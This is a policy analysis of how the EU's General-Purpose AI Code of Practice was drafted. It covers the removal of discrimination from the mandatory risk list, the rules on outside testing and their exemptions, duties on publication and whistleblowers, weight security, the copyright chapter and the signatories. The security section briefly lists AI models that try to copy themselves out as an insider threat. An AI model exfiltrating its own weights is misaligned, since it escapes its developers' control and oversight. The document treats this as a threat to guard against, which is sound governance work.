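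A company could therefore defend either answer in good faith. Keeping discrimination on the mandatory list would have settled the question for all signatories. Instead, each company reaches its own conclusion about each model, and the AI Office has to dispute those conclusions one at a time.

### Whether other laws fill the gap

The drafters' second reason was that other rules dealt better with discrimination and the other risks in the appendix. CDT's brief, published a week after the third draft, examined the laws the drafters had named and found gaps in each.

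The AI Act's rules on finished products, which it calls AI systems, matter most for discrimination. They are strict only for uses that the Act classes as high-risk, and a product can contain one of the most powerful models without falling into that class. Even for high-risk products, the developer has to manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by giving users technical information. It may not be able to do much about bias that comes from the underlying model. A separate duty to assess the effects on fundamental rights applies only to public authorities and some private organisations.

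The other laws cover less:

| Law | Why CDT thought it insufficient |
|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | Whether it applies to a particular model depends on a case-by-case assessment |
| Digital Services Act | Requires assessments of risks to rights only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Digital Markets Act | Applies only to designated "gatekeeper" companies and requires no assessment of risks to rights |

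CDT also pointed out that product developers would lack the information to do the job. Under the third draft, a model's provider had to document how it checked its training data for bias, but it did not have to share this with the firms that built on the model.

There is a case for the drafters' decision. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends partly on the employer's instructions and on how the employer uses the ranking, and the model's provider may know neither. Ordinary equality law, which CDT's brief doesn't discuss, also applies to employers whatever software they use. But a rejected applicant first has to suspect that the software was biased, and separate lawsuits against many employers would be a slow way to find a fault in one model.

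The chairs were more flexible in the second draft, where they accepted that a provider might sometimes be able to assess a risk but not reduce it, and did not treat this as a reason to leave the risk off the list. The final chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also includes the principle that providers should consider, as far as they can foresee it, the software into which others may build their model. A provider that has to consider such software when it assesses the risk of cyber-attack could also do so when it assesses the risk of discrimination in hiring. The existence of other laws is a fair reason for a lighter duty on discrimination, but providers should still have to assess it.

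### Pressure, law or the drafters' priorities

Industry pressure explains the timing well. Discrimination was mandatory in December, two of the largest companies asked for it to become optional, and it became optional in March. The joint letter quotes an explanation, which it links to the chairs' website, that the aim was to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a framework that "many companies are already using". According to the letter, only one of the company frameworks listed there was meant to deal meaningfully with human rights, and Google's and Meta's omitted bias. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues add that a participant at the civil society workshop on 24 March spoke of reducing requirements on companies so that Europe would not miss out on AI.

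But companies did not all want the same thing. Hugging Face's objections to the first list were close to CDT Europe's. Industry pressure alone also doesn't explain why the chairs made the search for unlisted risks compulsory in the final round, since large companies had no obvious reason to want that. Protests from legislators and civil society probably had some effect, although nobody has shown this directly.

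The drafters gave the legal explanation themselves, and it is a reasonable reading of the Act. The AI Office was advising them on the law, and it later took a similar view of high-impact capabilities in its guidelines. But Article 3(65) had the same wording in December, when the drafters quoted the specificity requirement and still listed discrimination. They might have noticed the conflict only later, perhaps because lawyers or companies pointed it out. They also applied the specificity test unevenly, since they kept manipulation on the list even though older models can produce propaganda as well as biased rankings.

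Others suspect that the drafters cared more about catastrophes. CDT Europe complained as early as December 2024 that the list favoured "catastrophic" and "existential" risks over harms that were already happening. Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension during the negotiations between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and those who wanted equal attention for fundamental rights.

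Indifference to discrimination does not explain its removal, because the same drafters had twice put it on the mandatory list. Bengio also led the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers bias and privacy alongside more extreme dangers. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which work on the governance of advanced AI, signed the joint letter, so some organisations concerned about powerful models also cared about rights.

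A milder version is plausible. The drafters were the same people in December and March, so their priorities cannot explain when discrimination was removed from the list, but may explain why it was chosen over other risks. If companies and the Commission wanted a shorter list, drafters who worried most about weapons and loss of control would have given up discrimination first. That choice would also have satisfied large companies, which escaped a new duty and were left mostly with risks they already tested for. Because the drafters and the companies could both have wanted the removal, it doesn't show which group brought it about. The AI Office's legal advice from those weeks might, but the chairs are not free to discuss it.

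Separate drafting may have made discrimination's removal from the mandatory list more likely, because nobody on the safety track was there as a specialist in equality law. Discrimination was one entry on a list written by people whose expertise was closer to the other entries. Authors and publishers, by contrast, had a chair who specialised in their rights. A working group on fundamental rights might have defended the entry harder, or at least answered the argument about specificity before March.

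### Judgements of the final compromise

Hacker and colleagues call the final text a compromise with a "fundamental rights gap". They acknowledge that the open search can still cover risks to fundamental rights, but doubt that providers and the AI Office will use it much for this, because the text focuses so clearly on the four specified risks. They blame the Act as well as the Code. In their view, legislators should define systemic risk by the harm it can do and decide separately which models are advanced enough for the stricter duties. A biased model would then pose a systemic risk whether or not older models had the same bias, and small developers could still be exempt.

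ALLAI, which had taken part in the working groups, was more satisfied. It counted the treatment of fundamental rights among the Code's strengths because the chairs had removed language that downplayed these rights and now required providers to take them into account. That is right as a comparison with the third draft, but it omits the loss of the discrimination entry, which had been in the first two drafts.

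In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) welcomed what they saw as the end of the two-tier list. They overstated the change when they wrote that the final version makes no distinction between systemic risks, since companies must always assess four of them and can rule out the others. They also wrote that discrimination left the mandatory list in the second draft, but that draft still included it. They still asked the AI Office to add discrimination when it reviews the Code, by 2027 at the latest.

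The AI Office would then have to decide whether discrimination meets the definition in Article 3(65), because the Code cannot extend the Act. Parliament and the member states could have removed the doubt when they amended the Act in July 2026, sixteen months after the negotiators' protest, but they left the definition unchanged.

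## Outside testing and other duties that companies resisted

A risk can stay on the mandatory list while the duties attached to it weaken. Companies objected to several of these duties, and they complained about outside testing after every draft.

The Act gave the drafters only a weak basis for requiring outsiders to test a model. Recital 114 expects providers to test "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". When the first draft appeared, The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* pointed out that the Act did not yet provide for external audits. A company could therefore argue that its own testers were enough, since they know the model best and using them keeps its secrets inside the company. But those testers work for a business that wants to release the model, and without outside tests the AI Office would have no second opinion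 on their results. The think tank interface (2025) called stringent third-party assessments vital to the integrity of safety processes and said that whether to make them mandatory was "fiercely contested".

### Four versions of the rule

| Version | When outsiders must test before release | If the company finds no evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Always, to a "sufficient" extent | Not covered |
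| December 2024 | If the company can't show that the model adds no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or lacks the expertise to assess the risk itself | It relies on its own tests and explains why |
| March 2025 | For every identified risk from 2 November 2025, unless the model is as safe as a qualifying older one | It allows for the extra uncertainty |
| July 2025 | For every identified risk, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" | It allows for the extra uncertainty |

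The November rule was broad, but nobody could have checked compliance with it because the drafters had not decided what "sufficient" meant. Their open questions in the European Commission's first draft were when outside testing was appropriate, who could do it, and how to allow for "the current immaturity of the industry".

Providers argued that there were too few evaluators to strictly require outside assessment, that it might be unnecessary and burdensome, and that it could become a "de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants wanted mandatory testing before release. The drafters recorded both positions in the European Commission's second draft without naming who held them.

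The fear of pre-approval had some basis, since under the November draft companies would have sent the AI Office their safety reports before releasing a model. In December the chairs moved the deadline to the time of release. They also let companies reject an evaluator's recommendations if the companies recorded the disagreement.

The December rule left a large gap. A company could avoid outside testing with "sufficient evidence" that its model added no risk, and that evidence could be a comparison with a competitor's model that the company knew little about. In March the chairs closed most of this gap. The older model used for comparison had to have passed the Code's own risk process or been on the market before 2 May 2025. It could not have any known serious safety flaws, and the company had to know enough about how it worked.

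The chairs made concessions in the same draft, the European Commission's third. They gave companies until November 2025 to find evaluators, again because participants had called the field immature. They also confirmed that a company could turn down an evaluator who would not protect its trade secrets, even if that left the company with no evaluator. Some industry bodies still called the external assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary of the draft, *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*.

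In July the chairs kept the rule and removed the grace period, but narrowed the outsiders' role. The March draft required outsiders to carry out risk assessments that included tests of the model, while the final text requires them to carry out only the tests. In the earlier example of a biological-weapons risk, an outside evaluator could confirm that the model solves 62% of the laboratory-planning problems, but no outsider would have to check whether 80% is a sensible threshold for the tier that bars release.

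### How outside testing works in the final chapter

The final rule is in Appendix 3.5 of the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. It applies to each systemic risk separately, and a company follows it in roughly this order:

1. The company checks whether the model is exempt for that risk.
2. If it is not, the company looks for an independent and qualified evaluator.
3. It gives the evaluator access to the model, information, time and other resources.
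4. The evaluator tests the model. The company may not store or analyse the test inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission.
5. The company includes any available report in its Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows. It explains why it chose that evaluator and whether the results influenced its decision to release.

An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and if the company does not control its conclusions. The definition doesn't forbid the company from paying the evaluator, but a testing firm that earned most of its income from one developer would have trouble meeting it. The chapter sets no limit on the share of income that can come from one company.

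A qualified evaluator must have expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and proper information security. It must also agree to protect commercial secrets if it needs to see any. Under the March draft, an evaluator could also qualify by being recognised by the AI Office, but the chairs left this option out of the final text.

Companies must give evaluators "adequate" access. Depending on the test, this can include the model's internal calculations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and a version with as few safeguards as possible, because refusals can hide what a model can do. Evaluators should also get relevant training data and earlier test results where appropriate. In March the chairs had told companies to give the least access that still allowed rigorous tests. They dropped that instruction in July, but companies must still guard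 against the security risks of deeper access.

The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate testing time for most risks and methods. A company that allowed three days would have to defend that decision.

### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

A company can skip outside testing for a risk by comparing its model with a "safe reference model". A model can serve as the reference if it has gone through the full risk assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report, or if it was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. In both cases, the company must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think that model's risk is unacceptable.

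The condition on earlier models is lenient. In their statement on the chapter, the chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the kind of model the chapter covers. Each developer could use its own model from this list as a reference, even if no outsider had ever tested that model for the risk in question.

Suppose the provider in the biological-weapons example makes a smaller, cheaper version of its model. It solves 45% of the laboratory problems, against 62% for the original, and also scores lower on tests of general ability. If the provider foresees no new way for the smaller model to cause harm, it can release the model without outside biological tests. This is sensible, because the original would be more useful to anyone looking for help with a weapon. The provider's next flagship model, which solves 75%, would not qualify for this exemption.

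A series of small improvements is harder to judge because they can add up. The company may disregard "minor increases" in capability that do not materially raise the risk. If each of five successors scored two percentage points higher than the one before, the company might call every step minor. Each successor would still go through the company's own full assessment, so it could become the reference for the next. The fifth would be ten points ahead of the last model outsiders had tested. The chapter has no explicit rule against this, although the company must justify each comparison in a Model Report and the AI Office could object.

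The March version of the exemption was stricter in this respect, because it allowed the new model no additional capabilities. The final text rules out only known differences that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk. The chairs did add one safeguard for cases where a reference model loses its status. The company then has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

### The exemption for companies that find no evaluator

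The other exemption covers a company that fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying the candidates it has identified. The chapter's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. With another 20 business days for the tests, a company would have to start at least eight weeks before release, and earlier if it needs time to negotiate a contract.

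Suppose the same provider publishes a call for evaluators of biological risk and receives three applications. One applicant has never tested an AI model, another has poor information security, and the third needs to see training details but won't keep them confidential. The provider can reject all three and continue without outside tests, but it must explain this in its Model Report and account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

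The chapter doesn't specify how much to widen the margin when no outsider has checked the result, so the effect depends on the provider. With the provider's usual margin of ten points, the model's score counts as 72%. If the provider doubled the margin, the score would count as 82%, and the model would land in the tier that bars release. If it added only two points, the score would count as 74%, and the model would stay in the tier below, where the provider could release it.

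The AI Office can check a company's search for outside evaluators by asking when the call opened, who applied and why the company turned them down. It would have more trouble proving that the company had made the work unattractive, for instance by offering too little money. The shortage of evaluators is a fair reason for this exemption, but it should become a weaker one over time, because requiring outside testing creates paid work for testers.

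### Access for outsiders after release

Evaluators can also study a model once it is on the market. Under Measure 3.5, a company must give an "adequate number" of them free access to the most capable version of the model, to its chain of thought if it has one, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company publishes its criteria for choosing evaluators. It may not retaliate against those who follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

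Later drafts both weakened and strengthened the duty to give outside evaluators access to models. In December the drafters asked for "non-restrictive" access to released models and suggested that evaluators could publish after 60 days. Participants objected to "non-restrictive", so in March the chairs accepted access through an ordinary software interface and let companies set stricter criteria for sensitive versions. But they also extended access to models without certain safeguards and cut the wait before publication to 30 days. In July they added access to the chain of thought, lengthened the wait slightly by counting business days, and exempted "similarly safe or safer" models.

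### Performance indicators and the dispute over detail

The drafters had planned from the start to attach performance indicators to the Code's measures, and the December draft contained examples with numerical targets:

- For the most serious risks, the engineering time spent on drawing out a model's full abilities should reach 75% of the time spent on the company's largest project outside safety.
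- Larger companies should devote 10% of their research hours to exploratory safety research.
- They should share at least three new testing tools with five other providers or evaluators.
- Every copy of a model's unreleased weights should have the required security controls.

In March the chairs dropped all the indicators and told participants not to expect any in the final Code. They considered several vulnerable to "specification gaming", which means meeting a target without achieving its purpose. A company could, for example, relabel ordinary product research as safety research to reach 10%. The chairs also thought that measuring hours of engineering work was a poor fit for how some companies were structured and would not have provided sufficient evidence. Some participants had read the indicators as compulsory, which the chairs said they had not intended.

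The Code arguably lost useful detail this way. It is much easier for an official to check a percentage than to judge whether a measure is "appropriate", and a company with good lawyers can defend a wide range of measures as appropriate. Some participants had asked for more detail about the required safeguards as early as the first consultation on a draft.

In a note to the December draft, the chairs replied that a fixed set of safeguards might become outdated or even "actively counterproductive". They preferred to require a level of protection in proportion to the risk and let companies choose how to reach it. This argument, which resembles Soder and Prović's point about specific rules, is persuasive for safeguards but less so for procedural rules. For example, one indicator in that draft gave companies 30 days to provide access after an evaluator's formal request, and no advance in AI would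 make that deadline obsolete.

The final text keeps some procedural numbers, including the 20 business days for testing and the five random samples from each relevant evaluation that go to the AI Office. It sets no targets for how much effort a company should put into safety.

### Reviews and incident records

Providers also complained about paperwork. In December the drafters wanted companies to review every six months whether their Frameworks were adequate, and to check six months after each release whether they had followed them. Many participants, providers in particular, preferred reviews triggered by material changes. The chairs largely agreed in March, when they removed the post-release check and made the regular review annual.

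The chairs reversed part of this in July. The annual review again covers whether the company followed its own Framework, and the chairs added a duty to update Model Reports for the most capable models every six months.

The period for keeping records of serious incidents rose from 12 months in the December draft to 36 months in March and five years in the final text. The chairs made the first increase because participants thought 12 months was too short.

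### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about dangers that appear in no report. In December the drafters summarised the main duties in the EU's whistleblower directive, such as confidential reporting channels and an acknowledgement within seven days, and applied them to companies with more than 50 employees. Small companies and civil society groups supported referring to the directive, but other participants warned that paraphrasing a law could create confusion about what it required.

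In March the chairs replaced the summary with a short promise not to retaliate against any worker who told the AI Office or national authorities about systemic risks. The promise applied to companies of every size, which addressed a concern that the directive left out the smallest. If the AI Office had a mailbox for such reports, companies also had to tell staff about it once a year.

The final text has no separate commitment on whistleblowers and instead lists non-retaliation in Measure 8.3 as one example of a "healthy risk culture". The wording is more detailed than before and mentions dismissal, legal action and hostile working conditions. But signatories have to promote a healthy culture and don't have to meet every example of one, so the promise not to retaliate no longer binds them by itself. The directive still applies as law, and the chairs asked the Commission for better protection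 when they published the chapter.

### Publication

Under the November draft, companies would have published their Frameworks and their reports on each model, with redactions for security and sensitive business information. Providers said that publishing model reports was overly burdensome and went beyond the Act. In December the chairs allowed companies to instead publish system cards, the summaries that developers often release with a new model. The chairs also presented redacting business information as a concession, although the November draft had already allowed it.

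The larger change came in March, when companies were required to publish only where necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The chairs acknowledged that publishing these documents was already common practice in the industry, but said the change fit the Act more closely. A company could still meet the requirement by publishing the Framework itself, with redactions. In July a summary became enough, and companies no longer had to publish anything about "similarly safe or safer" models.

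In July, MEPs protested against a last-minute removal of public transparency. The published drafts suggest they were right that public transparency had been reduced, but that the change came earlier than they said.

### Theft of model weights

A model's weights, which the final chapter calls parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, so weak security can undo most of the other safeguards.

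The November draft had no security standard. Participants asked for something more concrete, and in December the drafters chose Security Level 3 (SL3) on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. SL3 requires protection against well-resourced criminals and other non-state attackers, as well as insiders. The December draft also contained long lists of controls. Participants found these too prescriptive, so in March the chairs turned them into examples of how to reach SL3. The chairs also made SL4, a stricter level they had only encouraged in December, mandatory for companies that could reasonably foresee more capable attackers.

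In the final text, each company defines its own "Security Goal", which must cover several kinds of attacker:

- **Outside groups** of about ten professionals, as described earlier, with substantial hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company.
- **Insiders**, including executives, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models that try to copy themselves out. Accidental leaks count too.
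- **Other attackers** that the company expects, given what its models can do.

The chapter does not name governments among the attackers that companies must guard against. Each company decides which attackers it expects. A leading developer could hardly deny that a foreign intelligence service might want its best model, but even if it expects a state attacker, no fixed security level such as SL4 applies. The final controls also concentrate on the model's parameters, whereas the earlier drafts explicitly protected training code and unpublished research insights, which could help a thief build a similar model. A company needs outside security reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate.

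On the other hand, the controls themselves became firmer, because a company can no longer treat the listed ones as mere illustrations.

### Stricter or looser

The drafters usually attributed requests to "stakeholders", so it is seldom clear what safety researchers in particular asked for. The table lists the known requests and compares each version with the one before it.

| Duty | What participants asked for | March against December | July against March |
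|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Providers: no strict mandate. Others, including interface: mandatory testing | Mostly stricter | Mixed |
| Outside access after release | Limits on access to sensitive versions | Mixed | Mixed |
| Performance indicators | Less prescriptive rules | Looser | Unchanged |
| Regular reviews | Mainly providers: less paperwork | Looser | Stricter |
| Incident records | Longer storage | Stricter | Stricter |
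| Whistleblower protection | Some: include the directive. Others: do not restate it | Mixed | Looser |
| Publication | Providers: publish less | Looser | Looser |
| Protection against theft | More concrete rules, then less prescriptive ones | Mixed | Mixed |

In the closed final round, two duties became stricter, two became looser, three changed in both directions and one stayed the same. The two that became looser, whistleblower protection and publication, are the ones that would help the public learn about a danger. The two that became stricter mainly give the AI Office more information. As with the list of risks, the same three working groups were responsible for all eight duties, so separate drafting can't explain why some became stricter and others looser.

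## The copyright chapter and the companies that signed only part

The copyright rules also had their own drafters, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard. They worked under the same AI Office and on the same timetable as the drafters of the safety chapter, and their rules covered many of the same companies, so the two chapters are useful to compare. But the publishers, authors and picture agencies that wanted much stricter copyright rules had businesses and livelihoods at stake, while the organisations asking for stricter safety rules were mostly small non-profits.

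Article 53 requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A 2019 directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. Website owners often opt out with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated crawlers should not visit. The Code adds detail to the policy requirement, but Peukert and Castets-Renard state in the final Copyright chapter that following the Code does not amount to compliance with copyright law.

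### Datasets and infringing output

Two of the most disputed duties concerned data that a company gets from someone else and models that reproduce protected works.

| Version | Datasets from third parties | Infringing output |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "Reasonable" due diligence before signing a contract | Reasonable measures to reduce the risk in products built on the model; small companies exempt |
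| December 2024 | Due diligence, including reasonable efforts to get assurances, check them and, if necessary, sample the data | Best efforts to prevent overfitting; ban on infringing uses |
| March 2025 | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawlers followed robots.txt | Reasonable efforts against memorisation that repeatedly leads to infringement; ban, except for open-source models |
| July 2025 | None | Technical safeguards to prevent infringing reproduction; ban, or a warning for open-source models |

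Suppose a developer buys a million news articles from a data broker. Under the European Commission's second draft, the developer would have had to ask the broker about the articles' copyright status and whether the broker had lawful access to them, then consider whether the answers were plausible. If the assurances were too weak, it would have had to examine random samples. Under the third draft, it would only have had to try to find out whether the broker's crawlers had followed robots.txt, for example by looking at the broker's website.

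The final text of the Code requires no check. The crawling rules still apply if the developer hires the broker to collect the articles, but not if the developer buys a collection the broker already has. *EU publishes final draft of general purpose AI code of practice*, a commentary by the law firm William Fry, calls this a "practical blind spot".

The copyright chapter's demands were already limited to what was "reasonable" before the March revision, which Corporate Europe Observatory presented as a change from due diligence to mere "reasonable efforts". The November draft asked only for "reasonable" due diligence, and the December draft attached "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to almost every step. The bigger loss in March was that companies no longer had to look into whether a dataset complied with copyright law, only into how crawlers had treated a website's robots.txt file.

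Google and Microsoft had complained in their lobby papers that the December measures would "reverse the burden of proof" in copyright law. At the last plenary session, the copyright chair said he was thinking of dropping the dataset duty because every category of stakeholder had criticised it, according to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). COMMUNIA, which campaigns for users' rights and the public domain, took part in the working group. Rightsholders probably thought the duty too weak by then. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, called the third draft a "serious regression" in its statement *From bad to worse*.

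The drafters also weakened the duty on infringing output at first, but then strengthened it. In November they wanted providers to take measures against infringement in products that other companies built on their models, and encouraged providers to make those companies promise to avoid output "identical or recognisably similar" to protected works. COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) recounts that model providers and civil society groups both objected. They argued that the Act requires a copyright policy only from model providers, not from the makers of products.

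COMMUNIA also objected, on behalf of users, that a filter blocking all output similar to a copyrighted work would block lawful parodies, quotations and private copies.

In December the drafters turned to the model itself and asked for "best efforts" to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it can reproduce them. In the European Commission's third draft, this became "reasonable efforts" against memorisation, and only where a model would "repeatedly" produce infringing output. Corporate Europe Observatory mistakenly reported that the ban on infringing uses had also been replaced by a requirement to make reasonable efforts. The ban is in the next line of that draft, though with a new exemption for open-source models.

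In July the chairs dropped the term "memorisation", which the copyright chair had described as a technical term without a legal definition. They also removed the word "repeatedly". Signatories now have to implement "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent infringing reproduction, and the makers of open-source models must warn users against infringement. William Fry reads the changes as a move from reducing a risk to actively preventing it. The wording supports that reading, but a provider can still argue over which safeguards are proportionate.

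Other copyright duties also became firmer in the closed final round. Under the third draft, signatories had to make only "best efforts" to respect machine-readable opt-outs other than robots.txt. The final text commits them to respecting any such opt-out that follows a recognised standard or is widely adopted and generally agreed. COMMUNIA and the rightsholders had both asked for this.

The rule on piracy websites probably became stricter overall. It changed from "reasonable efforts" to exclude them from crawling to a plain commitment to do so, and the chairs removed the third draft's exception for sites with substantial legitimate uses. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin thought the rule had become slightly weaker because it now covers only sites that courts or public authorities recognise as "persistently and repeatedly" infringing, but the third draft already required official recognition.

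CCIA Europe complained on publication day that the copyright section "has worsened" and objected to "new" measures on complaints, search engines and opt-out standards. Most of these were not new, since the December draft already included a complaints procedure and a passage on search engines. The search-engine passage only encourages companies to act.

### Changes that both chapters shared

The copyright and safety drafters made several of the same changes at the same time. In March both dropped their performance indicators and relaxed their publication requirements. Companies now had only to consider publishing a summary of their copyright policy, and they had to publish safety documents only where necessary. In July both groups restored some of what they had removed.

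Two sets of experts working on different subjects probably didn't arrive at all of this independently. They shared a plenary, the AI Office's legal advice and a Commission that had promised no "extra burden", and any of these could explain the pattern. The chairs also announced the end of the indicators in an introduction to the whole draft. Separate drafting may have prevented trades between chapters, but it didn't protect either chapter from decisions and pressures that affected the whole Code.

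The chapters differ more in what they lost altogether. The copyright chapter lost its dataset check, while the safety chapter kept outside testing through every round. This doesn't prove that the safety chairs were tougher, because deleting a copyright duty does less damage. A clause added to the final text confirms that copyright law still applies to data scraped by others, so a publisher who finds its articles in a purchased dataset can sue. Someone who thinks a company's risk tier for biological weapons is too lenient has no obvious equivalent remedy.

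### Whether copyright drew pressure away from safety

An anonymous non-profit employee told Corporate Europe Observatory that resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" resistance on copyright. This is one participant's impression, and it dates from the spring of 2025, before the closed final months of drafting.

Other evidence supports this. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, told a Swedish ministry that copyright was the "make or break" chapter because it affected the data collection that the models depend on. Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* attributes the Code's two-month delay partly to the difficulty of getting both developers and the creative industries comfortable with the copyright rules. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels economic think tank, called compliance with the transparency and safety chapters "easy" and devoted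 its analysis to copyright.

This makes it likely that companies fought harder over copyright, but it doesn't show that they would have resisted the safety rules more if there had been no copyright chapter. They may have minded the safety rules less, since several were already testing for the listed risks and many would never have to follow the safety chapter.

Large companies also had enough staff to lobby on both subjects at once. Google Germany filed the unsigned industry paper on the second draft, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, according to the company's entry in the German parliament's register, Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). Under the heading "Scope Creep", the paper makes one point on copyright and one of similar length on risk assessment, followed by five more on disclosure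 and performance indicators. It shows no sign that copyright was crowding out Google's other complaints.

Criticism of the safety rules continued after the Code came out. CCIA Europe called the rules clearer than before but still "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", and gave external evaluations as its example. In *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), the German digital association Bitkom warned of difficult risk assessments and a heavy bureaucratic burden.

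Documents could settle the question, but most of them are not public. The AI Office has the written submissions from every round, so someone could count each company's comments on each chapter and assess how far-reaching its requests were. Minutes of the provider workshops would show how the companies used their time with the chairs. A list of the safety chairs' private meetings, like the one Peukert published, would also help.

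The timing of companies' requests would be the most revealing evidence. In March the copyright drafters gave companies much of what they had asked for. If copyright had been taking up their effort, their demands on safety should have increased in the following weeks. The MEPs who protested in July about weaker risk assessment may have been reacting to the result of such a shift. But the safety chairs also made some duties stricter in those months, so the published texts don't show whether the shift happened.

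### The adequacy assessment

In its assessment of 1 August 2025, the Commission concluded that the Code "adequately covers" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. It noted that the Code lacks formal performance indicators but considered the reporting commitments sufficient for now, especially those on systemic risk. It can reassess the Code later.

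The AI Board made its own assessment of the Code, and its members did not all agree. Belgium voted against the Code on 31 July because it offered too little protection for copyright, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgium votes against EU AI code of conduct amid copyright concerns*. Belgium had asked for simpler opt-outs, fair compensation for rightsholders and a ban on crawling websites that distribute illegal content. Its digital minister, Vanessa Matz, said afterwards the Commission had accepted that the Code might need revision sooner than the law requires.

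Belgium does not seem to have objected to the safety rules. But governments voted on the Code as a whole, so Belgium could reject the copyright chapter only by rejecting the safety chapter too. If enough governments had done the same, the safety chapter could have gone unendorsed because of a dispute over copyright, even though the two chapters had separate authors.

### Who signed

Companies had more choice than governments. On 17 July, a week after the Code was published, the Commission confirmed that companies could sign individual chapters, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers told they can opt out*. By 1 August the Code had 26 signatories, according to Kroet (2025).

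The European Commission's list had grown to 28 full signatories by April 2026. By September it had 21, because the Commission had removed eight names and added one. The Commission did not explain the removals on the list's web page. None of the eight, which included Accexible and Lawise, was a leading model developer.

| Company | What it signed | Reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Whole Code | Hoped the Code would give Europeans access to secure, first-rate AI tools; worried about slower development and departures from copyright law |
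| Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Whole Code | Various |
| xAI | Safety and Security only | Called the rest "overreach" |
| Meta | Nothing | Legal uncertainty; measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" |

The other fourteen full signatories are mostly smaller firms, including Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Cohere. The total of 21 is a poor measure of support for the rules on catastrophic risk because the list doesn't show which signatories have a systemic-risk model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company may sign the safety chapter even without one.

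Google signed the whole code despite its reservations. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* quotes Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, as fearing "departures from EU copyright law" and "steps that slow approvals". A company could therefore object strongly to the copyright rules and still sign every chapter.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced its decision on 31 July, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. The European Commission's September list confirms that it signed that chapter alone. xAI accused the remaining parts of the Code of "overreach", according to the trade publication TechInformed. It was the only partial signatory on the list.

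Meta's refusal is harder to attribute to copyright. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced it on 18 July, the day after the Commission confirmed that companies could sign single chapters. If copyright had been its only problem, Meta could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Kaplan objected to the Code in general terms and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". His objections were consistent with the lobbying paper Meta had written months earlier. Meta might also have found the safety chapter more demanding than some competitors would, since its own framework did not cover loss of control.

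No Chinese company was on the list of signatories in August 2025, as TechInformed noted, or in September 2026. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot have not signed. They don't seem to have given public reasons, and some of their models may fall below the computing threshold, as DeepSeek's account suggests for R1. Apple and Hugging Face, both reportedly invited to the provider workshops, have not signed either.

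### What separate chapters made possible

xAI could accept ten commitments on systemic risk without accepting anything on copyright. If companies had been able to sign only the whole Code, xAI might have refused it altogether, and the safety chapter would have had one fewer leading developer. But xAI might also have signed everything reluctantly, as Google did. Separate signing may therefore have gained a signatory for the safety chapter or lost one for the other two chapters.

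Conversely, the same design lets a developer of a very capable model sign the transparency and copyright chapters, leave out safety and still appear on a Commission list of cooperative companies. No company on the September list had done this. A company that did would gain little, because it would lose the benefits that signing brings for the duties on systemic risk and would probably attract questions about why it had left out that chapter.

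Partial signing probably had little effect on the text of the safety rules, because the Commission confirmed the option only after the Code was final. It required chapters that made sense on their own, with separate commitments and a separate line on the signature form, but it did not require separate drafting. One committee could have written such chapters, although separate authors may have made the division easier because each chapter already had its own recitals and style.

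### The duties of a company that does not sign

Meta still has to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55 that apply to its models, and xAI still has to meet the duties covered by the chapters it did not sign. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but their providers still need a copyright policy.

A non-signatory does not have to follow the Code's more specific rules. For example, it can choose a different way to assess loss of control, and it has not committed to look for an outside evaluator or to give one 20 business days. But it must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the law. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the Code, so even a company that rejected the Code may have to justify its measures by comparison with it. The AI Office may also ask more often for access to the company's models to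 evaluate them.

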